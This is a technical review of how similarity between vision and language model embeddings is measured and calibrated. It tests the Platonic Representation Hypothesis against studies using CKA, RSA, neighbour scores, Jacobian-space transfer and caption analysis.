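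The four-image example is small enough to try every pairing. There are 24 ways to assign four captions to four images, one of them correct. The correct pairing has an RSA of 0.37, but six of the 23 wrong ones score at least as high, so $p$ is 7/24, or 0.29. Two wrong pairings reach 0.60, including one that swaps only the captions of the two beach pictures. The threshold is the 23rd of the 24 scores, which is also 0.60. The correct pairing scores below that, so its calibrated score is 0.

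Rescaling can also reverse the ranking of two model pairs. Suppose a pair of large models has a CKA of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40, and a pair of small models has a CKA of 0.45 with a threshold of 0.20. The calibrated scores are 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 for the large models and 0.25/0.80 = 0.31 for the small ones.

When researchers report the best layer pair, they have to repeat the search in every shuffle. They apply the same random order to all the layers, score every pair, and keep the maximum. Gröger and colleagues confirmed with random data that correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not work, because the selection still favours pairs that score high by chance.

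For RSA, a shuffle only reorders the rows and columns of one dissimilarity matrix, so it takes little computation. Researchers must shuffle whole images rather than individual distances, because each image contributes to many distances, which makes them dependent on one another. An ordinary significance test for a correlation would treat the distances as independent.

The procedure assumes that if the models were unrelated, all pairings would be equally likely. Groups of near-duplicate photographs break this assumption, so researchers need shuffles that preserve the groups.

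### What remains of the convergence trend

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with 1,024 Wikipedia images and 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. For each similarity measure, they correlated the score with the language model's capability, before and after calibration. A correlation near 1 means that stronger language models agree more with vision models.

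| Measure | Trend before | Trend after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Nonlinear CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend largely disappears for CKA, which reflects the overall layout of the images, though 0.45 is not zero. The trend is almost unchanged for nearest neighbours. The comparison does not include RSA, so it does not show whether RSA rises with capability.

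Losing the trend is different from having no agreement. If every pair of models had a calibrated CKA of 0.2, from the weakest language model to the strongest, there would be real agreement and no convergence. In fact all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance, by CKA as well as by neighbours, and most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles allow. (With 1,024 images, even slight agreement can be significant, so these p-values say little about how strong it is.)

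Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the whole layout. This is a weaker claim, because two models with the same layout must also have the same neighbours. Koepke and colleagues argue that even this agreement about neighbours is coarse.

The Aristotelian hypothesis also excludes agreement on how close the neighbours are. The evidence is that a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs of images showed no significant agreement for most pairs of models. I find this less convincing than the rest of the evidence, because the raw scores were near 1 for all models. That suggests hardly any two images were close enough to count, in which case the measure could easily miss real agreement.

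### The same-modality ceiling and the noise ceiling

Calibration sets the bottom of the scale. The nominal top, a score of 1, is rarely a fair target because even two good vision models given the same images score below 1 against each other. A more useful upper reference is the same-modality ceiling, the score that two good models reach when both take images or both take text as input. A vision–language score of 0.3 would be impressive if two vision models scored 0.35 on the same images, but not if they scored 0.8.

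Herbst and colleagues used a wide range of such baselines for the neighbour score. Separately trained vision and language models could, surprisingly, agree as much as models trained to align images with text, but they agreed far less than pairs of models from the same modality. The score also depends on the size of the image set. When Koepke and colleagues went from 1,024 items to millions while keeping $k$ small and fixed, vision–language agreement dropped while same-modality agreement stayed stable, so the gap between them widened.

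This ceiling depends on which models researchers choose. Two sizes of DINOv3 share their training method and most of their design, so they would set a higher ceiling than DINOv3 and MAE. A vision model could also agree more with a language model than with another vision model, so the ceiling is not a strict limit. A score may fall below the ceiling just because the captions leave out details.

Studies with human data often estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could be expected to reach. Brain scans contain measurement noise, and people differ, so even a perfect model of the average person would not score 1 against any one person's data. The usual estimate, set out in the toolbox by Nili and colleagues, compares each person's dissimilarity matrix with the group average, once with that person included in the average and once without. The two results give a range for the ceiling.

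A trained network normally gives the same embedding every time it receives the same input, so its embeddings have no measurement noise and their noise ceiling would be 1. When two vision models score 0.8 with each other, the missing 0.2 reflects a real difference between them. A model that reaches the noise ceiling of a brain dataset has explained as much about the order of the distances as the data allow, while a language model that reaches the same-modality ceiling has only matched a second vision model.

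### How the choice of images creates or hides agreement

Neither reference point helps if the choice of images makes different models look alike. Suppose a vision model groups pictures only by setting and a language model groups captions only by animal. If every dog in the image set is on a beach and every cat is on a sofa, both models produce the same two groups, so the RSA score is high. Adding dogs on sofas and cats on beaches would reveal the difference.

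Two systems that represent different features can get a high similarity score if those features occur together in the images. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this the mimic effect. It uses the term "modulation effect" for the way the score depends on the image set.

Their simplest demonstration compares two systems on two clusters of points in a plane. One system measures similarity by the straight-line distance between points, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. With clusters centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1), the centres are 9.9 apart and point in very different directions, with a cosine of 0.25. Both systems separate the clusters, and their similarities correlate strongly. If the clusters move to (1, 1) and (8, 8) and the systems stay the same, the centres are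 still 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction, so the angle no longer separates the clusters and the correlation is low.

A larger experiment used VGG-16, an image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as dogs, ships and aeroplanes. Dujmović and colleagues trained a normal network on the photographs and measured how far apart it placed the categories. They then chose ten pixel positions, one per category, so that the distances between positions had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the distances between categories. For example, if the network placed dogs near cats, the dog pixel was near the cat pixel. They added to each photograph the pixel for its category and trained new networks on the altered set.

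The new networks learned to use only the pixel, classifying photographs perfectly when it was present and performing near chance when it was absent. Yet on 50 test photographs with the pixel, five per category, their RSA score with the normal network was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. Networks trained with pixel positions that were unrelated or negatively related to the category distances relied on the pixel just as much, but their scores with the normal network were much lower. Without the pixels, all the networks trained with them had low scores.

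Real photographs don't contain pixels arranged to copy a network's category distances, so Dujmović and colleagues also tested a less contrived arrangement. They used 910 images of human and animal faces and bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. They placed the pixels by hand to follow the ordinary hierarchy of these categories, with animate things nearer to each other than to inanimate ones. On 92 test images, networks that relied on these pixels matched recordings from the human inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that responds to objects, as well as a network trained on natural images did. The match was significantly lower when the pixels were placed at random.

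This result matters for vision and language because photographs and captions have the same kind of hierarchy. Pictures of animals share fur, grass and rounded shapes, and their captions share words such as "running" and "eating". A vision model that represented only texture and a language model that represented only verbs might therefore agree quite well about which pictures show animals. The experiments show that this can happen, but, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that it explains any particular published score.

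One reply, known as holism, is that the arrangement of similarities is the representation, so two systems with the same arrangement represent the same thing, whichever features produced it. This view has some appeal when the question is which images each model treats as alike. But it does not remove the modulation effect. The pixel-reliant and normal networks have similar arrangements on one version of the photographs and different ones on the other, so a holist would still have to specify which images were used.

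The same dependence appears in ordinary models and datasets. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) computed CKA between 64 vision models on 23 datasets and checked whether the pairs that were most similar on one dataset were also most similar on another. Pairs with very high or very low average similarity were fairly stable, but those in the middle varied considerably. Self-supervised models gave more consistent results than classifiers or models trained on images with text, which is another reason to prefer a model such as DINOv2 for these comparisons. The study did not include language models, so a separate test is needed to measure how much vision–language scores vary across datasets.

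### Making a score more informative

The simplest precaution is to use varied image sets. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing systems on more datasets than is usual, and sampling from them in more ways. If two models agree on holiday photographs, street scenes and product pictures, their agreement is less likely to come from a single accidental link between features than if they agree on only one of these.

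Controlled contrasts are more decisive. Researchers can cross two features, such as animal and setting, so that each animal appears equally often in each setting, and then see which feature determines the similarities in each model. They can also look for "controversial stimuli", images for which two models' predictions conflict. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a later paper on the same problem, argues that RSA studies need to manipulate images in this way to remove the confounds.

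When researchers cannot change the images, they can try to remove similarity that is already present in the input. Gröger and colleagues mention a regression method of this kind by Cui and colleagues. A simple version is partial correlation. Let $r_{VL}$ be the correlation between the vision and language distances, and let $r_{VP}$ and $r_{LP}$ be their correlations with distances between the raw pixels. The agreement that remains after allowing for the pixels is

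$$r_{VL\cdot P}=\frac{r_{VL}-r_{VP}\,r_{LP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{VP}^2)(1-r_{LP}^2)}}$$

If the three correlations were 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30, the remaining agreement would be 0.30. This adjustment only accounts for similarity that researchers have thought to measure. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that completely removes unknown confounds from natural images. The adjustment can also remove too much. Photos of beaches look alike partly because they show beaches, so adjusting for visual similarity also removes some of the similarity in content.

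If the images have category labels, researchers can run another check by shuffling captions only within each category, so that a beach picture gets the caption of some beach picture. The mismatched pairings keep any similarity that comes from both models separating beaches from kitchens. The correct pairing can score higher only if the models also represent differences among beaches or among kitchens in similar ways.

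## What vision and language models agree on and where they differ

Vision and language models agree fairly well about which broad kind of thing a photograph shows, but much less about how individual photographs relate to one another. Koepke and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They tested how the neighbour score changes as the image set grows, then used labelled photographs to find out what kind of structure the models share.

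### Searching fifteen million images instead of a thousand

Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images from the original Platonic test as queries, but looked for their neighbours in larger collections of one million Wikipedia images and 15 million web images. They first removed duplicate captions and near-duplicate images, because a second copy of a photograph would be its nearest neighbour in any model.

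In a small set, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. The average cosine similarity between a caption and its closest match in OpenLLaMA was 0.50 among 1,024 captions and 0.76 among a million. In DINOv2, the figure for images rose from 0.80 to 0.91. Two models may therefore pick the same neighbour in the small set just because it contains nothing better.

With more candidates, the agreement almost disappeared:

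| Images searched | Score, $k=10$ | Score, $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Most matches that remained in the larger collections were near-duplicates the filter had missed, such as a crop shifted by a few pixels.

Agreement between models of the same modality fell much less as the collection grew. With $k=1$, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every collection size up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which were trained differently, scored lower than either pair. No same-modality score fell by more than half, while the vision–language score fell by a factor of about 50, so a larger collection doesn't destroy agreement by itself.

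Koepke and colleagues also found the decline when they chose the best layers again at each collection size, tried larger models, or replaced OpenLLaMA with Gemma and Mistral. Longer captions raised the scores, but they still fell as the collection grew. A video model and an audio model, each compared with a language model on 100,000 items, showed the same pattern.

Relative to chance, however, agreement grew with the size of the collection. With $k=10$, a score of 0.135 is 14 times the chance level for 1,024 images, and 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million. Koepke and colleagues put the second figure at about 800, which does not fit their own scores. They reply that identical representations would share all their neighbours in a collection of any size, whereas these models share fewer than one in a hundred. That seems right as an argument against full convergence, but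 the multiple over chance still shows that knowing the language model's neighbours greatly narrows the search for the vision model's, although missed duplicates account for some of the excess over chance.

### Why a stable score points to coarse structure

The score hardly changed as the collection grew when $k$ was kept at 1% of its size. That is about ten images in a collection of 1,024, but 150,000 in a collection of 15 million. Two models can agree on the 150,000 images nearest to a picture of a town hall if they both put public buildings closer to it than animals or football matches, even if they disagree about which other town hall it most resembles.

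The original test, which used ten neighbours among 1,024 images, also measured this coarse agreement. Even this agreement is partial, since a score of 0.135 means the models share only about one neighbour in seven.

Gröger and colleagues found that agreement about neighbours survives calibration. Calibration corrects for chance, but it can't make a coarse measurement finer. Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement in that study covered neighbourhoods of about 1% and therefore reflected the same broad overlap as the global measures. Their objection to the word "local" is persuasive, but the agreement itself is still real.

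### Comparing categories and individual images

Koepke and colleagues then turned to the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 photographs in each of 1,000 classes. A Gemini model wrote a description of about 500 words for each photograph. They compared the vision–language scores with the scores of two vision models, which serve as the ceiling:

| Measure | Vision–language score as a share of the vision ceiling |
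|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA over all images | 51–58% |
| RSA within classes | 77–85% |
| RSA between class averages | about 84% (0.79 against 0.94) |

CKA makes vision and language models look much more similar than RSA does, because CKA depends largely on the few directions with the most variation. The size of the RSA gap depends on which score between vision models serves as the ceiling. Vision models from one family scored about 0.95 with each other, but DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored about 0.82. A vision–language score of 0.55 is 58% of the first ceiling and 67% of the second.

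To find where the models agree, Koepke and colleagues divided each model's embeddings into eigenmodes, which are directions ordered by how much the embeddings vary along them. They rebuilt the embeddings of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA from only the first $j$ eigenmodes of each and computed RSA for different values of $j$.

Agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with three eigenmodes, which hold 27% of the variance in DINOv2 and 31% in OpenLLaMA. Adding the rest lowered agreement to 0.55, while CKA fell by only 0.01. The peak came at three eigenmodes in 23 of 24 comparisons involving twelve language models, so the result was not specific to OpenLLaMA.

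The remaining, smaller eigenmodes contain structure that vision models share with each other, and language models with each other, but that the two kinds of model do not share. The stronger evidence that these eigenmodes are not just noise comes from Koepke and colleagues' same-modality comparisons. Adding the eigenmodes lowered agreement between two vision models by only 0.02 and between two language models by 0.003, whereas noise specific to each model should have lowered it much more. Koepke and colleagues also point out that each model's rebuilt embeddings matched its own full embeddings better as they added eigenmodes. This is weak evidence because the match would improve even if the added eigenmodes were noise, since embeddings rebuilt from all the eigenmodes are the full embeddings.

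### Is the gap really widest in fine structure?

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the gap is largest where structure is most fine-grained. This fits the eigenmode results if "fine-grained" means directions with little variance, but less well if it means the order of images within a class, because the models reach 77–85% of the ceiling within classes, compared with 51–58% over all images.

The low overall score must come mainly from the relation between individual images of different classes, such as whether a particular dog on a beach is more like a horse on a beach or a cat on a sofa. The order within classes cannot explain the score, since fewer than one in a thousand of the pairs in that test are from the same class. The arrangement of the class averages cannot explain much of it either, because the models also reach about 84% of the ceiling on that.

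Koepke and colleagues found that the smaller eigenmodes lowered RSA by 0.10 to 0.25 for individual images, but by only 0.05 to 0.08 when they replaced each class with its average embedding. The smaller drop could mean that the disagreement is within classes. It is just as consistent with disagreement about individual images across classes, because averaging also removes the setting, pose and lighting of individual photographs from the distances between classes.

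Even two vision models agree less about which images are most similar when those images come from different classes. With one image per class, an image's ten nearest neighbours must all come from other classes, and pairs of vision models shared 48–68% of these neighbours. With twenty images per class, when most neighbours could come from the same class, they shared 73–82%.

The within-class figure calls for some caution because two vision models may agree less about the order within a class than about the whole set, which would make their level of agreement easier for a language model to approach. Koepke and colleagues also chose the best layers separately for that measure. Still, the results suggest that vision and language models share broad categories and a fair amount of the order within them, and differ most in how they weigh features that cut across categories, such as the setting.

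A statistical model by Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, shows how different weights could produce this pattern. They write the embedding of an item $X$ as

$$f(X)=A\,\bigl(Z(X)\odot M(X)\bigr)+\eta$$

Here $Z(X)$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the item has, and is the same for every model. The weights $M(X)$, the directions $A$ that represent the attributes, and the noise $\eta$ differ from model to model. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry.

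Bangachev and colleagues prove that when noise and overlap between attributes are small, an item's neighbourhood consists roughly of the items that share enough attributes with it. Good models should therefore have similar neighbourhoods even if their overall layouts differ. In a crowded collection, many items would share enough attributes, and which of them ranked nearest would depend on the weights. That would explain why the neighbour score falls as the collection grows.

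The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which re-express each embedding as a small number of active features chosen from thousands. These features often agreed better between vision and language models than the original embeddings did. However, assuming a common $Z$ is optimistic for captions, because captions leave out attributes that are visible in the image.

### Which layers and how many dimensions

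Identifying an image's neighbours takes more than the three eigenmodes that may give the best RSA score. Herbst and colleagues reduced the embeddings to their main directions of variation before computing the neighbour score on the 1,024 Wikipedia images. Keeping 40% of the variance preserved or slightly raised the score for most models. About 100 dimensions, out of as many as 5,120 in the language models, were enough for most of the agreement, but it collapsed when far fewer were kept.

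These results are compatible with the eigenmode experiment. A few dimensions can separate animals from vehicles and indoor scenes from outdoor ones, which settles the order of a great many pairs in RSA. Picking out the ten nearest images among 1,024 requires more distinctions. So the shared structure seems to be richer than three broad contrasts, though still much smaller than either model's full embedding. (The two experiments also used different images and captions.)

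In Herbst and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison, DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B agreed mainly in their later layers, with a peak score of 0.143. Between vision models, the highest score was 0.538, also in later layers. Qwen3-8B and the text embedder NV-Embed-v2 scored around 0.5 across many early and middle layers. Language models may agree with each other from the early layers on, whereas a vision model probably has to build a more abstract representation from pixels before it resembles a language model.

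### Comparison with models trained on images and text together

Separately trained vision and language models can agree more closely than CLIP's two encoders, which learned together. Herbst and colleagues found neighbour scores above 0.3 on COCO and on DOCCI, a collection with long human-written captions, when they paired DINOv2 or DINOv3 with the best text embedders. CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, scored lower. The newer Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, also trained on images and text together, scored higher than all of them.

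One likely reason is that CLIP's training only pulls each image towards its own caption and away from other captions. It does not require the images closest to a photograph to match the captions closest to that photograph's caption. A model can therefore retrieve captions from images well and still have a low neighbour score.

The comparison on DOCCI also put CLIP at a disadvantage, because its text encoder accepts only 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Herbst and colleagues had to split longer captions and average the parts. But the separately trained models also scored higher than CLIP on COCO, where captions are short enough to avoid this problem. Their scores were still well below the scores of around 0.5 for two models of the same modality.

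### Cosine gaps and analogies

Gideoni and colleagues argue that the differences between the modalities are permanent. Their first piece of evidence is the root-mean-square gap between cosines on COCO photographs and captions:

| Models compared | Approximate gap | Ratio to the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two sizes of text embedder | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Two sizes of DINOv3 | 0.07 | 1.3 |
| CLIP image and text encoders | 0.15 | 2.9 |
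| DINOv3 and a text embedder | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| DINOv3 and CLIP image encoder | 0.55 | 10.9 |
| Text embedder and CLIP text encoder | 0.56 | 11.2 |

The gap between vision and language models is about three times the gap within either group. But the two largest gaps in the table are between models of the same modality, so the measure reflects something besides modality.

An offset between the models' cosines, as in the four-image example, could explain the threefold gap. Such an offset can arise when all of a model's embeddings share a fixed component. Subtracting the average embedding before computing the cosines would remove that component. Bangachev and colleagues found that doing this and then rescaling the embeddings to length 1 consistently raised agreement between models. A fairer test of the gap would apply the same correction first.

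The second piece of evidence is a test of analogies. In many text models, the embedding of "queen" is close to that of "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Gideoni and colleagues took a standard set of such analogies and collected about five to ten images from Wikimedia Commons for each word. They averaged the embeddings of each word's images to get vision embeddings for 746 concepts. They then tested 15,455 analogies, counting one as correct if the right concept was among the ten nearest to the calculated point.

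Every text embedding model got more than 75% right, while every vision model got less than 45% right. The average rank of the right answer was greater than 100 for all the vision models, compared with 373.5 for random guessing.

This is a large difference, but the choice of analogies favours text. The set was made for testing word embeddings, and its concepts include "smartest", "unreasonable", Oman and Wichita. A handful of photographs of Wichita can hardly show which state it is in. The test shows that language models encode relations that pictures do not convey. A set of visual analogies, such as the same street by day and by night, might well favour the vision models.

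### How good can a linear map be?

Gideoni and colleagues use a theorem to argue from the failed analogies that no linear map can connect the two kinds of embedding. Let $v_i$ be the embedding of concept $i$ in one model and $w_i$ its embedding in the other. A linear map that sends every $v_i$ exactly to $w_i$ exists if and only if, for every choice of numbers $a_i$,

$$\sum_i a_i v_i=0\quad\text{implies}\quad\sum_i a_i w_i=0$$

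Any analogy that holds exactly in the first model, such as "horse" plus "stripes" equals "zebra", must also hold in the second for the map to exist.

The theorem is correct, but little about real embeddings follows from it, because their analogies hold only approximately. An analogy found only in language also rules out an exact map from language to vision, but most systems that describe images need a map in the other direction. And if each vision embedding has 768 numbers, a linear map can generally fit all 746 concepts exactly, for the reason Kornblith and colleagues gave, and still fail on others.

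*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun, tests how well an approximate map works on images that were not used to fit it. They fitted a single rotation from DINOv2 to each of several text encoders, using 30,000 captioned photographs. (When the embeddings differ in length, "rotation" includes dropping some dimensions.) They then used each rotation to pick the caption of a new photograph from 1,000 candidates.

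| Text encoder | Correct caption ranked first |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model | 24% |
| BERT-base, an older language model | 27% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, a text embedder | 48% |
| CLIP text encoder | 49% |
| Chance | 0.1% |

A map that finds the right caption for a quarter to a half of all photographs is useful, but it falls well short of showing that the two representations are the same. The figure for Qwen2.5 may be too low because it comes from the last layer, and the figure for the text embedder may be too high because its training data included captions from the same collection.

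Allowing the map to stretch the embeddings does not necessarily help. Balestriero and LeCun replaced the rotation with an unrestricted linear map in a captioning system built on their own text encoder. On a standard measure of overlap with human captions, the system's score rose slightly on the collection used for fitting, from 0.504 to 0.531, but fell on COCO, from 0.802 to 0.635.

Maps between vision and language models do much worse with concepts that were missing from the data used to fit them. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with linear maps between an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model. The system chose the right label out of 1,000 for 3.8% of images of the missing concepts, compared with 81% when training had included those concepts. More complex maps did no better.

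### When separately trained models must agree

The main result of Balestriero and LeCun's paper, which appeared in October 2026, is a theorem in favour of convergence. It concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn to give similar embeddings to two related inputs, called a positive pair. A further condition stops the network from giving every input the same embedding. In the simplest version, the network $f$ solves

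$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}f(x)=0,\ \ \mathbb{E}f(x)f(x)^{\top}=I$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are a positive pair and $I$ is the identity matrix. The conditions centre the embeddings and make them vary equally in all directions.

Suppose the world consists of a finite number of scenes, each with its own image and description, and that positive pairs link the same scenes equally often in both modalities. The loss for each network then depends only on which embedding each scene receives, so the minimisation problem is the same for both and has the same solutions.

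The solution is unique apart from a rotation if there is a gap between certain eigenvalues of a table $K$. The table records how often positive pairs link each two scenes, adjusted for how common the scenes are. For embeddings of $k$ numbers, the $k$-th eigenvalue must be larger than the next, not counting the first eigenvalue, which is always 1.

The pairs will seldom link exactly the same scenes in practice. If the two modalities have tables $K_1$ and $K_2$, the theorem's extension gives

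$$\text{misalignment}\ \le\ \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\delta}\,\|K_1-K_2\|_F$$

where $\delta$ is the eigenvalue gap for $K_2$ and the misalignment is the root-mean-square distance between paired embeddings after the best rotation. The bound is loose: in 300 simulated worlds, the misalignment never exceeded 18% of it.

The theorem has the same weakness as Huh and colleagues' derivation because both require inputs that identify the scene. An extension allows many captions for one scene, but each caption must still identify the scene it describes, and the caption about the bus does not.

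The theorem also doesn't cover the models in most published comparisons. DINOv2 learns from crops of the same photograph, which share lighting and viewpoint as well as content. A next-word predictor learns from the beginning of a text and its continuation, which share an author and style. Balestriero and LeCun show that this training has a similar mathematical form, but it determines the embeddings at best up to a linear map that may stretch them. Two perfectly trained next-word predictors could therefore have different cosines between their embeddings.

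On this account, agreement between models is partial because they use some of their dimensions for features specific to one modality, such as the wording of a caption. To test the idea, Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder on different descriptions of the same web image. The 109-million-parameter encoder reached a neighbour score of 0.184 with DINOv2 on the Wikipedia set, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B. An encoder of the same size trained to predict the next word of the same texts scored 0.111.

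The choice of training pairs clearly matters a lot. But this encoder got more information about images than a usual text-only model does, because its training data grouped sentences by the picture they described, and an AI captioner that could see the pictures wrote most of those sentences. Even with that help, the score of 0.184 is far below the scores for two vision models.

### Agreement about what changes the output

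Another result in favour of convergence, from November 2026, concerns how models use their representations. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, looked for the direction in a model's hidden layer that most increases its tendency to produce a given word. They calculated it as

$$v_t=J^{\top}u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the vector that the output layer uses to score word $t$, and $J$ is the average effect of small changes in the hidden layer on the final layer. For an image classifier, $t$ is a class instead of a word. The set of these directions is the model's Jacobian space.

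Murphy and Brostow's vision models included 19 image classifiers trained only on photographs and class numbers, with no text. For each pairing of a classifier with a language model, they fitted a rotation on just under 600 class names. They then took the language model's direction for a class left out of the fitting, rotated it into the classifier, and added it to the classifier's hidden layer while it processed a photograph. This raised the odds of that class about twentyfold relative to the other classes. Transfer from classifier to language model had a similar effect, and transfer had an effect both ways in all 437 pairings.

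Gideoni and colleagues' experiment, which also used an image classifier, had a success rate of only 3.8% for missing concepts, but its test was harder. It required the right class to come first among 1,000, while Murphy and Brostow measured how much the right class gained.

In Jacobian space too, the models agree only partly, and they agree better about the broad kind of object than about the particular one. On a logarithmic scale, the rotated direction had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction for the same class. An unrestricted linear map did little better, at 23–27%. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. The rotated direction raised the target above all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

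Jacobian space contains one direction per word or class, averaged over many inputs, so it doesn't directly show which photographs a model represents as similar. The directions that make "dog" more likely could match in two models even if the models represent different dog pictures as similar.

The classifiers also had category labels, a limited form of language that Li and colleagues suspected of helping vision models match language models. When Murphy and Brostow tried DINOv2 and DINOv3 with a simple classifier added on top, the agreement disappeared. The neighbour score in Jacobian space was 0.140, below the 0.174 they obtained with randomly initialised layers, and it was lower for larger models. The embeddings of these self-supervised models still resembled those of language models, so models can represent the content of an image similarly but differ in which changes would alter their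 output.

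## What captions leave out, and what they add

A language model sees only captions, so when it disagrees with a vision model about two photographs, the captions themselves may be the cause.

### From the photograph to the embedding

A person or a captioning model decides what to mention about a photograph and puts it into words. The language model processes those words using what it has learned from other text. A researcher then chooses a layer and pools its activations into one embedding.

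The first step, from image to caption, probably loses the most. One caption in DOCCI, the collection with long human-written descriptions, spends about 180 words on a black teddy bear propped against a dresser. It gives the colour of the paws, the state of the bow and the position of the shadows, but not the grain of the wood, the number of drawers or how much of the frame the bear fills. A vision model could use any of these missing details to compare the photograph with others.

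Captioning models leave things out too. In *Vision-Free Retrieval* (2025), a study of image search through text, generated descriptions of COCO photographs included the exact names of 69% of the labelled object classes. The true omission rate is lower than the remaining 31%, because a description that says "sofa" where the label says "couch" counts as a miss. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), Wang, Isola and Cheung had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about images from machine-written captions alone. It got about 65% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

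The writer also decides what matters, depending on the caption's purpose. Wikipedia captions often identify a thing without describing it. In the Wikipedia data that Koepke and colleagues used, 2,716 images had the caption "coat of arms" and 2,361 had "Town hall". Any given language model produces the same embedding for all those town halls. What a captioning model mentions depends on its instructions. In *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision* (2026), the shortest captions had to state a count or a relation whenever a longer description mentioned two or more objects. That rule would make "two" and "next to" more important to the similarity of captions.

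Nothing later in the chain can recover what the caption lost. If $X$ is the image, $T$ the caption and $Z$ the caption's embedding, then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;T)\le H(T)$$

where $I$ is the information that one thing carries about another and $H(T)$ is the information in the caption itself. *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision* puts a thirty-word caption at about 100 nats, or 144 bits, judging by how well a small language model predicts its words. Six uncompressed pixels take up as much space. On the other hand, 24 bits are enough to single out one photograph among 15 million, so even a short caption has room to identify its image. Most of that room goes to what people find worth mentioning, and some of it to phrasing.

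Pooling can weaken details that are in the caption. The word "red" contributes 10% of an average over ten words, but only 0.2% of an average over 500. The real dilution is smaller because the numbers for later words also reflect the words before them, but some details in a long caption may still have little effect on the embedding.

### What the language model adds to the words

A language model also adds knowledge that is not in the caption. Wang and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3 models continue each caption for 128 tokens, then averaging the models' internal states over the continuation. These averaged states had a higher neighbour score with DINOv2 than the states from reading the caption once. Prompting the models to imagine seeing the scene raised the score further, while prompting them to imagine hearing it lowered the score.

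One of the Wikipedia captions was just "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a dish. Without a cue to imagine seeing it, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard in Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue, the model described fried rice, omelette and sauce, and the neighbours were other plates of food.

The model has no information about the particular photograph beyond its caption, so it can only add what such a dish usually looks like. The added description also has to suit the scene. Agreement with DINOv2 fell when Wang and colleagues attached ten random visual words to each caption. It also fell when they rewrote the model's continuations without sensory words.

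Elaborating on short captions makes their embeddings more similar to a vision model's, but this doesn't work for long captions. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of embedding the same captions with Qwen3-8B: averaging over the caption's own tokens, or averaging over a description the model generated when prompted to imagine the scene. The table shows how much CKA with DINOv2 changed when they used the generated description.

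| Captions | Average length in tokens | Change in CKA |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12 | +0.099 |
| CC12M (web captions) | 25 | +0.107 |
| Wikipedia | 42 | +0.211 |
| Stanford paragraphs | 54 | +0.014 |
| DOCCI | 141 | −0.144 |
| Densely Captioned Images | 167 | −0.067 |

These collections differ in more than length, so Schnaus and colleagues also shortened the DOCCI captions while keeping the images fixed. With a smaller Qwen3 model, the change was −0.108 for full captions, −0.057 for half captions and +0.087 for the first sentence alone. They suggest that a long caption already contains the visual detail that the model would otherwise supply. That would explain the absence of a gain, but not the loss. The loss probably occurred because the generated description replaced the caption in the average and contained less detail. It had at most 128 tokens, fewer than the average DOCCI caption.

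### Which edits to images and captions break the agreement

Editing the images or captions shows which parts of them the models' agreement depends on. He, Trott and Khosla (2025) did this with 1,000 COCO photographs in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*. They fitted a linear map from one model's embeddings to the other's and measured how well it predicted the embeddings of items left out of the fitting. Unlike RSA, this gives a separate score for each direction. The table shows the results for DINOv2 with two families of language model, BLOOM and OpenLLaMA.

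| Edit | Predicting image embeddings from captions | Predicting caption embeddings from images |
|---|---|---|
| Image in greyscale | no drop | no drop |
| Image rotated by 15 degrees | no drop | no drop |
| Foreground objects only | lower | lower |
| Background only | lowest | lowest |
| Caption's nouns only | no drop | lower |
| Nouns and verbs only | no drop | lower |
| Words in scrambled order | no drop | much lower |

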